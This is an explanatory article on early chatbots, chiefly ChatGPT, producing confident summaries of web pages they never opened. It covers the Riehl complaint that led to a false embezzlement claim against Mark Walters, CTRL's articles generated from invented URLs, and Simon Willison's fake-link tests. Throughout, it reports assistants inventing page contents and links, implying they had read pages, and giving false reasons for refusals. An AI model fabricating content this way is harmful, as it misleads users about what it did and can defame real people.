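# Chatbot Summaries of Web Pages the Chatbot Never Opened

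## Assistants without web access and what a link gives them

Between late 2022 and 2024, many people pasted links (URLs) into chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard and asked for summaries of the pages. Some of these assistants could not open the pages but often returned confident summaries anyway, based on the words in the link and patterns learned in training.

A fabricated summary appears to summarize a page whose text the assistant never received. The term refers to where the words came from, so a fabricated summary can still be partly or even wholly right. If the page was in the training data, the assistant can reproduce facts from it (recall). The assistant may also be able to infer the subject from the link (inference from the address).

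One exchange of this kind, from May 3, 2023, is unusually well documented because it ended up in court. Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, wanted a summary of a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, pasted a link to the same document, and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. One second later, ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. After two more attempts with the same link, it produced a summary, according to the think tank AEI's account of the judge's decision. The summary falsely described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio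 host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

ChatGPT never requested the document from the foundation's website. Riehl asked about it both ways on the same day, and ChatGPT answered accurately when he supplied the text but invented an answer when he supplied only the link. This is only one user and one document, and OpenAI wrote its brief as the defendant in Walters's defamation suit, so it had every reason to stress the warnings Riehl saw. OpenAI adds that Riehl and Walters later tried to recreate the mistake and that there is no evidence ChatGPT ever repeated it. The false accusation against Walters may well have been a fluke, but the software produced it in an entirely ordinary way.

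### From typed characters to a summary

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that continues text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model predicts the missing word, at first more or less at random, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that more likely words score higher. Over millions of sentences, the predictions become good. OpenAI stresses that the weights hold patterns rather than copies of the training text, although a model can reproduce facts, and sometimes phrases, that appeared often enough.

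OpenAI's explanation uses whole words for simplicity. Models actually work in tokens: short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark, each with its own number. A link breaks up in the same way as any other text. The site name, the slashes, the hyphens and the words between them all become tokens. An early ChatGPT user who pasted a link therefore set off the following steps:

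1. The software converted the conversation so far, link included, into tokens.
2. The model computed, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it came next.
3. The software picked one of the likely tokens, with some randomness, and added it to the end.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeated until the model produced a token that marks the end of a reply.

In symbols, if x is the conversation and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

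P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The link is part of x, but the page it points to is not in the formula, and nothing in the loop opens a connection to a website. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* said in March 2023 that the only thing a language model can do out of the box is "emit text," and that another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. A model without such a process can still produce the sentence "I have read the article."

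When an assistant can fetch pages, separate software requests the page from its server and inserts the text into the prompt. The model then runs the same loop as before, but the reply now has probability P(y | x, d), where d is the text of the page. The model can now draw on the page, though it can still garble what the page says.

OpenAI's first browsing tool was a text-only browser that found material through Microsoft's Bing search service. It could make only GET requests, which retrieve a page without submitting anything. It obeyed robots.txt files, which tell automated visitors what to leave alone on a site, so a barred page could produce a "click failed" message. It also displayed the sites it had visited, which is important to anyone sorting through old screenshots. *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, an article by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) built around tests with invented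 links, shows a browsing session in which a notice above the summary records the click on the page.

Bing's own chatbot fell somewhere in between. Willison quotes a Microsoft executive confirming that it used the latest snapshot in Bing's search index and made no live request. A reasonably recent stored copy is enough for a summary because the page's text still reaches the prompt.

An assistant without the page could decline to answer, but some of the limitations OpenAI (2022) listed in the post that launched ChatGPT probably help explain why it might answer anyway. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. When a request was ambiguous, it usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking. Repeating the same prompt could also change the result, which fits Riehl's experience of getting a refusal and then, two attempts later, an invented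 answer. An update two weeks after launch made ChatGPT less likely to refuse questions in general, though no evidence connects that change to links in particular.

OpenAI told users about this limitation in its help page *What is ChatGPT?*, which describes the assistant as "not connected to the internet," with limited knowledge of events after 2021. But a user who had just pasted a link and received a fluent summary of the page had what seemed like good evidence to the contrary.

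The 2021 date is the model's knowledge cutoff, the point after which its training data holds little or nothing. ChatGPT's cutoff in this period was September 2021, even though the underlying GPT-3.5 model finished training in early 2022. The foundation filed its complaint about 20 months after the cutoff, so ChatGPT cannot have been recalling the document. It is much harder to tell where a summary of an older page came from. An accurate summary of a 2019 article might draw on the article itself, other coverage of the same events, or a good guess from the link.

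### What a reader can guess from an address

Riehl's link revealed little about the document. It contained the foundation's site name, a folder for May 2023 and the file name "Dkt-1-Complaint.pdf," which refers to the first entry on a court docket. A person could guess from this that the file was a legal complaint somehow connected to the foundation, but not who was suing whom. Riehl's request added a little more, since he had asked about accusations against "the defendant."

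The invented summary follows these clues fairly closely. In the text that the legal scholar Eugene Volokh reproduces from Walters's lawsuit, the summary correctly called the document a legal complaint and named the foundation's founder as the person bringing it. It named the wrong defendant, whose identity appeared in neither the link nor the request. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the chatbot inferred the content from those clues, though a single reply can't establish which tokens influenced the summary.

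News addresses usually carry more information. Here is a made-up one in a common format:

`example.com/technology/2023/10/03/chatgpt-plugs-into-real-time-web-again-48213`

In a real address, the site name identifies the publisher, and therefore the language, the house style and probably the article's length. The section, "technology," narrows the subject and suggests the intended reader. The date limits which events the article could cover, and comparing it with the model's cutoff shows whether the model could recall the article. Most of the information is in the slug, the string of descriptive words near the end, which publishers usually take from the headline. This slug gives the product and the news, and the word "again" implies an earlier launch that did not last. The final number identifies the article in the publisher's database and doesn't help in guessing the subject.

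The date and slug imitate those of a real Fortune newsletter, Sage Lazzaro's *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose* (2023), so we can check a guess against the text. An informed reader who saw only the address could safely write that ChatGPT can search the live web again, that OpenAI had tried this before, and that doubts remain about accuracy. All of that is in the newsletter. But the same reader would not guess that much of the piece is about TikTok as a rival to Google, including a survey in which 51% of Gen Z women preferred TikTok for search, or that it closes with a woman who made $104.75 in an evening by labeling data. A summary written from the address would look right to anyone who knew the topic, but it would leave out most of what they could learn from the article.

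### When ChatGPT and Bard could reach the web

Whether a bad summary counts as a case without browsing depends first on when the chatbot wrote it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the dates of ChatGPT's browsing changes in 2023, and its *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) gives the later ones. Willison's *Google Bard is now live* (2023), posted the day Bard opened, gives Bard's opening date.

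| Date | Change | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT launches without browsing | No browsing for anyone |
| March 21, 2023 | Bard opens | People admitted from a waiting list |
| March 23, 2023 | ChatGPT browsing begins as an experimental plugin | Users admitted from a waiting list |
| May 12, 2023 | Browsing enters beta | Subscribers to the paid Plus plan, over the following week |
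| July 3, 2023 | OpenAI disables browsing | Nobody |
| September 27, 2023 | Browsing starts to return | Paying users |
| October 17, 2023 | Browsing leaves beta | Plus and Enterprise users |
| October 31, 2024 | ChatGPT search launches | Plus and Team users, and people on the search prototype's waiting list |
| December 16, 2024 | Search expands | All logged-in users |
| February 5, 2025 | Search expands again | Everyone, with no account needed |

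Press accounts are less reliable on these dates. Lazzaro puts the first release of browsing in June 2023, and PC Gamer's *Oh dear, ChatGPT can once again browse the internet* puts it in July, while the release notes have the beta starting on May 12. OpenAI withdrew browsing in July because it had found that the feature could reproduce a page's full text if a user asked for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the Internet again*, users had been getting around publishers' paywalls this way. Meanwhile, people without browsing were getting summaries of pages ChatGPT had never received.

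The date of an exchange is rarely enough to establish whether the chatbot could browse, because that also depends on the user's plan and chosen mode. Riehl took out a paid subscription on the day of his exchange, six weeks after OpenAI began letting people try plugins, and Volokh reasonably assumed that Riehl had used a plugin for reading PDFs. But browsing did not start to reach Plus subscribers in general until nine days later, and OpenAI, relying on a sworn statement, identified the version Riehl used as GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no internet connection. His case therefore belongs with those without browsing, even though he had a paid subscription.

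The same reasoning applies to other reports. In June 2023, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could browse only after turning the feature on and selecting it for the conversation. In August they could not use it at all. When browsing came back that autumn, users had to choose "Browse with Bing" under GPT-4, and PC Gamer noted that the free version, still on GPT-3.5, appeared to have been left out. Third-party extensions complicate this, since some supplied web text to ChatGPT when it had no built-in browsing.

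Even with browsing switched on, an assistant could fail to open the page. The relaunched tool did not open pages on sites that blocked it, and The Decoder found that it could no longer read the latest news from the New York Times. An assistant that fails to fetch a page has only the address to work from, much like one that never tried. From October 2024, ChatGPT could also decide whether to search, so the user might not have picked a mode.

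It is harder to tell what Bard could read. On the day it launched, Willison wrote that it could clearly run searches but, unlike Bing, did not show what it was searching for. Running a search is also different from opening a link that a user has pasted. A Bard summary from the spring of 2023 might therefore have been based on search results about the topic, the page itself or the address alone, and the user could not see its searches to check.

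## Writing a page from its address: CTRL in 2019 and ChatGPT's imitation terminal in 2022

A language model can write a whole news article from only a web address, and researchers at Salesforce built one that did this three years before ChatGPT. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) wanted to give users more control over what a model writes. They put a label, called a control code, in front of the training text so that a user could later type a label and get text of that kind. Given the label "Horror" and the opening words "A knife," CTRL wrote a scene with a scream and a spider. Given "Reviews" and the same words, it wrote a four-star product review.

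Most labels were single words for a source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. For OpenWebText, a set of web pages in the 140 GB training collection, the label was "Links" followed by the page's address, so CTRL was trained on many addresses, each followed by the text of its page.

The model learns the probability of a text given its label:

p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ p(xᵢ | x<ᵢ, c)

Here x is a text of n tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and x<ᵢ is all the tokens before it. The control code is c, which for these web pages includes the address. The bar means "given," and ∏ means multiply the n probabilities together. This is the same kind of product as the one for a ChatGPT reply, with the address in place of the conversation.

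Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, −log p(xᵢ | x<ᵢ, c), summed over all tokens. As a made-up example, suppose the next word in a 2014 article is "Obama." If the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. If the address contains "2014" and "us-president," and the model uses them to raise the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.7. Over many pages, reductions like this push the model toward using whatever in an address helps predict the text. CTRL was trained on chunks of at most 512 tokens, with the address only at the start of a document, so it probably learned most about how articles open.

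### Seven addresses that led nowhere

After training, CTRL accepted any address, whether or not a page existed there. Keskar and colleagues published its output for seven addresses they had made up to look like those of real news sites.

| Site | Date in the address | Slug | What CTRL wrote about |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | September 20, 2007 | us-president-meets-british-pm | George W. Bush and Tony Blair discuss Iraq at 10 Downing Street |
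| CNN | September 20, 2014 | us-president-meets-british-pm | Barack Obama meets David Cameron |
| CNN | September 20, 2018 | us-president-meets-british-pm | Donald Trump and Theresa May meet for the first time |
| CNN | September 20, 2018 | star-spotted | Astronomers discover an extremely bright object |
| ET Online | September 20, 2018 | star-spotted | The actor Winona Ryder is out with friends in Manhattan |
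| CNN, style section | September 20, 2018 | george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on the future of his acting career |
| CNN, politics section | September 20, 2018 | george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on the Trump administration |

Changing only the year replaced both leaders. The word "star" meant an object in the sky on a news site and a celebrity on an entertainment site, and moving the Clooney interview to another section changed its subject. CTRL also imitated each site's format. The Ryder story has a reporter's name, a publication time and a photo credit, and several of the CNN pieces begin with video player labels.

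The articles are poor journalism. Blair had left office in June 2007, so the British prime minister on the date in the first address was Gordon Brown. Trump and May had already met in January 2017, and in the article about them Trump decides that Britain should leave the European Union. The Ryder story credits its scoop to E! News, a competitor of the site in the address. CTRL got the period and general subject right but filled in details that fit them loosely, including direct quotations from Blair.

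None of the seven pages existed, so CTRL cannot have recalled them, though it may well have reused phrases from real articles about the same people. The researchers chose which examples to print and did not count how often a changed word had the intended effect. Their table is good evidence that a model can write a page from its address, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it does so.

CTRL shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT worked this way. OpenAI has not published the format of ChatGPT's training text, so outsiders don't know whether each page's address came before its text. Even if it didn't, ChatGPT could have learned to connect addresses with content, because people often paste a link next to a description of the page.

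### Recall or a good guess

An assistant without browsing can summarize a page accurately either by recalling the page itself or by inferring its contents from the address. For old, famous pages, it is nearly impossible to tell which it did. For example, the address of Wikipedia's article on Bill Gates ends in "Bill_Gates." If the model writes that Gates co-founded Microsoft and later became a philanthropist, it could have recalled this from the article or inferred it from the name, since the same facts appear on thousands of other pages.

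Call the accurate summary A. How far it favors one explanation over the other depends on the ratio

P(A | recall) / P(A | inference)

For the Gates article, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the ratio, so we can learn almost nothing from the summary about where it came from. The ratio grows only if the summary includes a detail that the address doesn't suggest and other pages don't repeat, such as an odd figure from halfway down the article. If the summary includes a point that most articles on the subject make but this one doesn't, the model was probably guessing.

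How much the model can guess depends on the address. About two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christoph Cemper, in *Can ChatGPT crawl live data from URLs?*, explained that entering a link did not make ChatGPT visit the page. Cemper, who had a business in prompt templates, thought links were useful anyway. They might point the model to an old version of the page, or just supply relevant words. He contrasted these two addresses:

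`www.my-camping-shop.com/folding-mattresses`

`www.coolstuff.com/c12/p422`

The first gives both the product and the type of shop. The second contains a vague site name and two catalog codes, so a model that had never encountered the page would have almost nothing to go on. Cemper reported no measurements, but his pair is useful for working out what a correct summary can mean:

| | Page in the training data | Page not in the training data |
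|---|---|---|
| Descriptive address | Recall or inference, with no easy way to tell | Inference from the address |
| Opaque address | Probably recall | Probably luck, or clues elsewhere in the conversation |

An accurate summary of `/c12/p422` would be much better evidence of recall than an accurate summary of the mattress page, because the model would need to have learned which page went with those codes. Invented links, such as the four Willison tried in March 2023, rule out recall because no such page exists.

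### Sorting pages by address alone

Researchers were measuring how much a web address reveals about its page long before people pasted addresses into chatbots. They wanted programs to be able to sort pages without fetching them. In 2004, Min-Yen Kan's *Web page classification without the web page* proposed splitting an address into words, expanding them where necessary, and using the result to guess the page's category.

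A year later, Kan and Nguyen Thi, in *Fast Webpage Classification Using URL Features*, tested a more elaborate version on about 4,100 university pages. Their program separated run-together words, turning "activatealert" into "activate alert," and took account of the words' positions and order in the address. It then labeled each page as belonging to a student, a faculty member, a course or a project. The researchers trained it on all but one of the universities and tested it on the remaining one, so it could not succeed by memorizing that university's naming habits.

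The program was right 76.18% of the time with the address alone and 78.39% with the full text. With both, it reached 80.98%, so the address must have given it some information it had missed in the text. The gap between address and text was wider on a score that gives all four categories equal weight (0.525 for the address, 0.603 for the text). An earlier program had reached 92.08% with the full text, and Kan and Nguyen Thi thought the difference might come from their stricter test. An address may be a worse substitute for a page than the two-point gap in accuracy suggests.

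Baykan, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) used about 3 million labeled addresses in *A Comprehensive Study of Features and Algorithms for URL-Based Topic Classification*. When their programs assigned a topic, it was typically right about 86% of the time. The researchers could raise this accuracy above 90%, but the programs then found only 30% to 40% of the pages on a topic, because many addresses don't contain enough words to identify it.

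Some clues are also misleading. *Organize the Web* (2025) used a language model to sort web pages by topic and format. It told the model that a page's address might help but warned against relying on simple patterns. For example, a page with "/blog/" in its address might be an organization's announcement. A model given only a site's name may have little to say. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) had GPT-4 rate the political bias of news sites from their names, without internet access, and GPT-4 declined to classify about two thirds of them.

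These results don't measure how accurate fabricated summaries are. Kan and Nguyen Thi's program chose among four labels, while a summary of a few paragraphs makes dozens of separate claims. An assistant could correctly guess that a page describes a chemistry course and still invent the instructor, the textbook and the exam dates.

### What models learn from addresses in training

In 2025, several groups returned to CTRL's idea, mainly to make training cheaper. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site name before each document, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org," and left the names out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. After 160 billion tokens, their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match that, so the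 method used a third less data. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, used full addresses and found a larger saving in training data, with 60 billion tokens matching the results of ordinary training on 100 billion. But the benefit depended on the length of the prompt. With five worked examples before each test question, their model averaged 47.8%, against 46.7% for ordinary training. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. They also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data and tests.

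Neither saving measures how well a model can guess a page from its slug. When Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. The strings meant nothing, so the benefit must have come from learning which documents belonged together.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that a model trained with full addresses improved unusually quickly at predicting the text of the pages. They attribute this to copying. The part of an address after the site name often works as a "brief synopsis" of the page, so it already contains some of the words the model has to predict. This is the same mechanism as in CTRL, measured here on ordinary web pages.

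The same researchers tested the parts of an address separately. The full address gave an average test score of 47.7%, the site name alone 47.2%, and the rest of the address 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. They also found that the model directed much of its attention (the weight it gives to earlier tokens) to "https://," which doesn't help predict a page. Attention therefore may not show which words shaped a fabricated summary.

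A model trained with labels can come to depend on them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using artificial languages where they could control exactly how much a label revealed. Models trained with labels predicted text much better when the label was present, but no better than other models when it was missing. Given a five-token prompt and no label, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while one trained with the most detailed labels never did. With 25 tokens, the two performed about equally well.

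We don't know ChatGPT's training format, so the most useful comparison may be with a model trained without addresses in front of its documents. Gao and colleagues tested such a model. It produced less toxic text when they put "en.wikipedia.org" in the prompt than when they gave it no prompt, although the effect was stronger in the model trained with site names. Made-up site names hardly affected the ordinary model's score on the ten standard tests, which went from 55.7% to 55.8%. An address can therefore change the tone of a model's writing without special training, but these experiments don't show how much it would change the facts.

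Developers have since used the approach in at least one released model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training examples that begin with the type of content, the language, the domain and the source. The paper appeared more than three years after the first ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence about that model.

### Invented links to real stories

CTRL could also write an address to fit a story. Its published samples include a post about bacteria that survive in high levels of carbon dioxide, with a link in the format of National Geographic's news site. The link has a date and a slug containing "methane-bacteria-carbon-dioxide." CTRL wrote the headline first, then the link, and then the rest of the story.

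ChatGPT was still doing this in June 2024, when Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked it for links to major investigations by publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI. It gave invented links for at least ten publications, including the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal. For a story in The Atlantic about a database of pirated books, ChatGPT supplied this ending:

`technology/archive/2023/09/books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement/675324`

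The ending of the real address was:

`technology/archive/2023/09/books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement/675363/`

The section, year and month are correct, and the slug is one an editor might have chosen. ChatGPT also invented an address for the Financial Times, which identifies articles by long strings of letters and digits. The string looked convincing but led to an error page.

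Most of these tests used GPT-4o, which could browse, but Nieman Lab got the same kind of result when ChatGPT did not browse. In one case, ChatGPT dated a 2019 investigation of the director Bryan Singer to October 2014 and invented a matching link, which redirected to an article about the militant group Boko Haram. Nieman Lab did not calculate an error rate, and some links were correct, including one to Politico's publication of the leaked Supreme Court decision on abortion.

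ChatGPT almost always named the right news organization, even when it got the link wrong. A model can evidently learn a fair amount about a story without learning its address.

Invented links are common, but they are easier to catch than invented summaries. In *Trapping LLM Hallucinations Using Tagged Context Prompts* (2023), wrong links substantially outnumbered correct ones for every model tested without supporting text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a program can check whether an address exists. To catch an invented summary, someone has to open the page and read it.

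### A Linux terminal inside ChatGPT

Within days of ChatGPT's launch, Jonas Degrave got it to produce web pages by asking it to pretend to be a computer, an experiment described in Hackaday's *A VM In An AI*. He told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, the window where a user types commands and reads the results, and to reply only with what the terminal would display.

Degrave began with ordinary commands. ChatGPT listed the contents of directories, "created" a file of jokes and displayed it when asked. It gave the correct output for a short program that finds prime numbers. Another, deliberately compact program took 30 seconds on his own computer and only about 10 in ChatGPT, and he joked that the imaginary machine was already faster for some purposes. ChatGPT had written a likely result without running anything, and the time this takes depends on the length of the reply, not on how much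 work the program would have needed.

Degrave then tried the internet, in roughly this order:

1. He used `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, on the BBC's site. ChatGPT displayed a normal response.
2. He looked up the version number of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on the code-hosting site GitHub. ChatGPT answered 1.12.1.
3. He opened pages in `lynx`, a browser that shows only text, and went to the address of ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT displayed a page where a language model called Assistant was waiting for messages.
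4. He used `curl`, a program for sending requests to web servers, to put a question to this Assistant. It gave a sensible explanation of artificial intelligence.
5. He asked the imaginary Assistant to act as a Linux terminal, and it did.

ChatGPT inferred a believable page for its own address from the address itself, `chat.openai.com/chat`, and from its existing description of itself as an assistant trained by OpenAI. ChatGPT had only just launched and its training data ended in September 2021, so the real page was almost certainly not in that data.

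Willison (2022), in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, recommended the post on December 5 and described the replies to `curl` as hallucinated. Some readers found the exchange hard to believe. One wrote on a discussion forum that it seemed nearly impossible without a real Linux machine or a lot of cherry-picking, and asked whether anyone could confirm it.

Others tried it, with mixed results. In one long session from December 4, ChatGPT "compiled" a small program that printed "ho ho." When the user changed every h in the code to a g, it correctly printed "go go." Later the user stored the letters A, X, T and H in four files and asked for their contents in a certain order, a much simpler task for a real computer than compiling and running the program. ChatGPT returned a jumble that included B, C and D, which were not in any of the files. Two other people had trouble with the simulated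 internet connection, and one of them got it working only by pretending to look up the site's numerical address by hand.

The PyTorch version number is harder to explain. Version 1.12.1 came out on August 5, 2022, almost a year after ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. Degrave suggested that the machine must be in an alternate universe. Hackaday attributed the number to the model having trained that summer, but OpenAI had said that GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022. One reply isn't enough to show how ChatGPT got the number. It might have picked it up during the later training that turned GPT-3.5 into a chatbot, or it might have guessed correctly, since version numbers follow a predictable sequence and 1.8 and 1.9 were out before the cutoff.

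A live connection is a worse explanation than either. PyTorch 1.13 had come out in late October, so a real check of the current release in December should have returned that version. An assistant can produce a fact from after its cutoff without looking anything up, so a recent detail in a summary doesn't prove that the assistant read the page.

A model can produce both Degrave's imaginary web pages and a fabricated summary in the same way, by continuing a conversation that contains an address. Degrave wanted a simulation, so inventing a page was the correct response. He had also told ChatGPT not to explain itself, so a warning that it had no internet access would have broken his instructions. But someone who pastes a link and asks for a summary wants to know what a real page says, and hasn't given the assistant permission to make it up.

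## Simon Willison's four invented links, March 2023

Degrave knew his terminal was imaginary, but many people who gave ChatGPT a link believed it was reading the page. In March 2023, Willison cited a recent example in which someone had asked ChatGPT to list the processors on a page of Microsoft's documentation site, at an address ending in `windows-11-22h2-supported-intel-processors`. ChatGPT produced a list as if it had opened the page.

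ChatGPT is very unlikely to have recalled the page, which was newer than its training data. "22H2" is a version of Windows 11, and Neowin's *Microsoft quietly updates Windows 11 22H2 AMD and Intel supported CPUs* reported that Microsoft posted a separate processor list for it about a month after the update began rolling out. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft updates list of supported processors for Windows 11* dates that list to October 2022, 13 months after ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff.

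ChatGPT may not have needed to open the page. Microsoft already had a processor list for Windows 11 in August 2021, and Neowin noted that the system requirements had hardly changed since the first release. ChatGPT could have recalled much of the older list and taken the product, version and chip maker from the page's address. Willison didn't print ChatGPT's list, but even a completely accurate one could have come from this older material.

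Links to pages that never existed avoid this problem. Willison made up four links in the format used by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and asked ChatGPT to summarize each one. He published the results on March 10 in an article that became the first in his series *Misconceptions about large language models*.

| Date in the address | Slug | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Taylor-Swift-is-secretly-a-panda | Refused, because the article was "entirely fictional" |
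| March 2023 | Taylor-Swift-discovers-new-breed-of-panda | Refused, because the article was fictitious and Ars Technica does not publish fake news |
| March 2023 | Taylor-Swift-argues-for-science-education | Refused, because the article was hypothetical and came from the future |
| March 2021 | Taylor-Swift-argues-for-science-education | Summarized the article in detail |

All four addresses lead to a 404 error, which a web server returns when it has no such page. A program that requested them would have gotten the same error each time, but ChatGPT gave four different replies. None of its three refusals gave the real reason, which was that it couldn't open web pages. In the first refusal, it added that it could not generate fictional content, though it later did so for the fourth link. In the second, it suggested that the user might have clicked on satire made to look like news, and asked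 for a different article to summarize.

One invented summary proves that ChatGPT could write a convincing account of a page it had never received, but not that it had no web access, because a program could request a page, fail to get it and make up the contents. ChatGPT had no web access when Willison published his article, because OpenAI first released the browsing plugin 13 days later.

### Changing only the year

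The last two links differ only in the year, which apparently determined whether Willison got a summary. Changing the year also affected CTRL's invented articles, where it replaced one pair of leaders with another.

Willison attributed the refusal to ChatGPT treating March 2023 as the future. The wording supports him, since ChatGPT described an event that "has not happened yet, in March 2023," when it was already March 2023. The model's training data ended in September 2021, after March 2021 but before March 2023.

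The cutoff may not be the whole explanation, though. In another conversation, apparently from the day Willison published his article, a user asked ChatGPT for the time on a clock website. ChatGPT eventually answered 11:21 a.m. on March 10, 2023. The user objected that it was 9:17 a.m. UTC but did not dispute the date, and ChatGPT then reported that the website showed 9:18. ChatGPT had plainly invented the time, but it had probably received the date in hidden instructions from OpenAI. If Willison's conversation included the same instructions, ChatGPT called March 2023 the future even though its prompt contained the current date.

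The year might also have made no difference, since ChatGPT can reply differently to the same prompt. Suppose that ChatGPT would refuse either version of the link with the same probability, r. The chance of a refusal for 2023 followed by a summary for 2021 is then

r × (1 − r) ≤ 1/4

with the maximum at r = 1/2. So a model that ignored the year completely could still produce Willison's result as often as one time in four. He appears to have taken only one reply for each link. If he had asked for each version ten times and received ten refusals and ten summaries, the corresponding chance would be at most (1/4)¹⁰, or less than one in a million. The refusal's reference to the future makes pure chance less likely than the formula suggests, but we still don't know how often changing the year would have changed the outcome.

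All three links that ChatGPT rejected were dated March 2023, so the year alone could explain every result in the table. Willison thought ChatGPT had rejected the two panda links because of their content, which is the natural reading. A panda link dated 2021 would have helped to separate the two explanations, but he doesn't report trying one.

Neither panda refusal mentions the date, which favors Willison's reading. But the reasons ChatGPT gave are weak evidence of what caused the refusals. ChatGPT writes one token at a time, and all three replies open with an apology and a refusal. The reasons that follow may simply be plausible ways to continue after "I'm sorry, but I cannot summarize this article."

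The screenshots carry counters from 1/4 to 4/4, which suggests that Willison edited a single prompt three times instead of sending four separate messages. If so, the earlier refusals were not in the conversation when ChatGPT wrote the fourth reply and could not have influenced it.

### Why the refusals looked like a check of the web

Willison had used ChatGPT since its launch and was testing it because he was sure it could not open links. But when it refused to summarize the two panda links, he had a "moment of doubt" and wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability.

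His doubt was reasonable. An assistant with web access would decline to summarize the panda pages after finding that they didn't exist, but one without access could also decline because the URLs were absurd. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether the assistant has access. Unfortunately, many people would try a ridiculous link first.

Everyday use would strengthen the wrong impression that the chatbot opens the pages. Most addresses of real articles look plausible, because they describe things that happened or that an editor found believable, while most addresses that people make up as a joke do not. A model that responds only to plausibility will therefore summarize many real pages and reject many fake ones, much as it would if it were checking the links.

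The two explanations predict different results only for a plausible-looking link to a page that doesn't exist. An assistant that had looked for the 2021 page should have reported it missing. When Willison posted the experiment on Mastodon, he stressed that all the links were fake and that ChatGPT refused only the ones that seemed unlikely to exist.

He called this "an enormous usability flaw" and wrote that he had nearly fallen for it. For readers who still didn't believe him, he suggested adding words to a link that ChatGPT had apparently opened, a method other people also used that spring. He also suggested comparing two invented articles about angry Nickelback fans demanding refunds, one with a New York Times address and one with an address from The Onion, a satirical site. This resembles CTRL's "star-spotted" example, in which the same slug produced different stories on different sites,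 but Willison printed only the prompts.

In August 2024, Willison added a note that the article was no longer accurate and changed "can't" to "couldn't" in its title. He warned that other tools might still appear to open links without doing so.

### One missing page, two invented summaries

When a preview of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, came out, Willison gave it two of the same links. For the Microsoft page, GPT-4 replied that it could not access live websites and that its knowledge ended in September 2021. It said Windows 11 supported Intel's 8th- to 11th-generation processors at that point and recommended checking Microsoft's site for the 22H2 list. This is close to the best answer a model without browsing could give, though it left out the few 7th-generation processors that Microsoft had added in August 2021.

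For the 2021 Taylor Swift link, GPT-4 wrote a summary with no warning. It described a different article from the one ChatGPT had described.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of article | A report about a tweet by Swift | An op-ed by Swift |
| Occasion | A National Science Teaching Association conference | None given |
| Swift's message | Science education is important, and science teachers deserve thanks | Science literacy matters, research needs investment, and everyone should have access to good teaching |
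| Other topics | The 2017 March for Science, politicians who deny climate change, and celebrity endorsements | Climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence |

The summaries agree that Swift supports science education, which is in the slug. Both also mention climate change, an easy guess for an article about science and public life. Almost everything else differs. The word "argues" could describe a tweet or an op-ed, and each model made up its own version.

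Even someone who couldn't check the link could tell from the disagreement that at least one summary was wrong, because the same article can't be both a report about Swift's tweet and an op-ed by Swift. Agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the summaries were right, because two models working from the same slug can easily make the same guess.

One reply from each model is too few to tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from chance. A second attempt with ChatGPT might have produced an op-ed too. The prompts also differed slightly, since only the link Willison gave GPT-4 ended in a slash.

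Willison could not find a pattern in when GPT-4 refused and when it made up a page. Perhaps "22H2" identified the Microsoft page as later than the cutoff, while the Swift link had a date well before it. But one prompt asked for a list and the other for a summary, so the type of request could also have mattered. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4, so these two replies are evidence only about the preview.

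### Refusals with the wrong reason

Even when ChatGPT refused to summarize a page, it could leave the user believing that it was able to open links. Willison pasted a link to a Google Doc that anyone with the link could view. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the document and asked for its text or "a publicly accessible link."

The first suggestion would have worked, but the second was useless because the link was already public and ChatGPT couldn't open links of any kind. Someone who believed it might spend time adjusting the document's sharing settings, or try a different link and get an invented summary. The refusal is less surprising, since Google Docs addresses are long strings of characters that, like Cemper's catalog codes, give no hint of the content.

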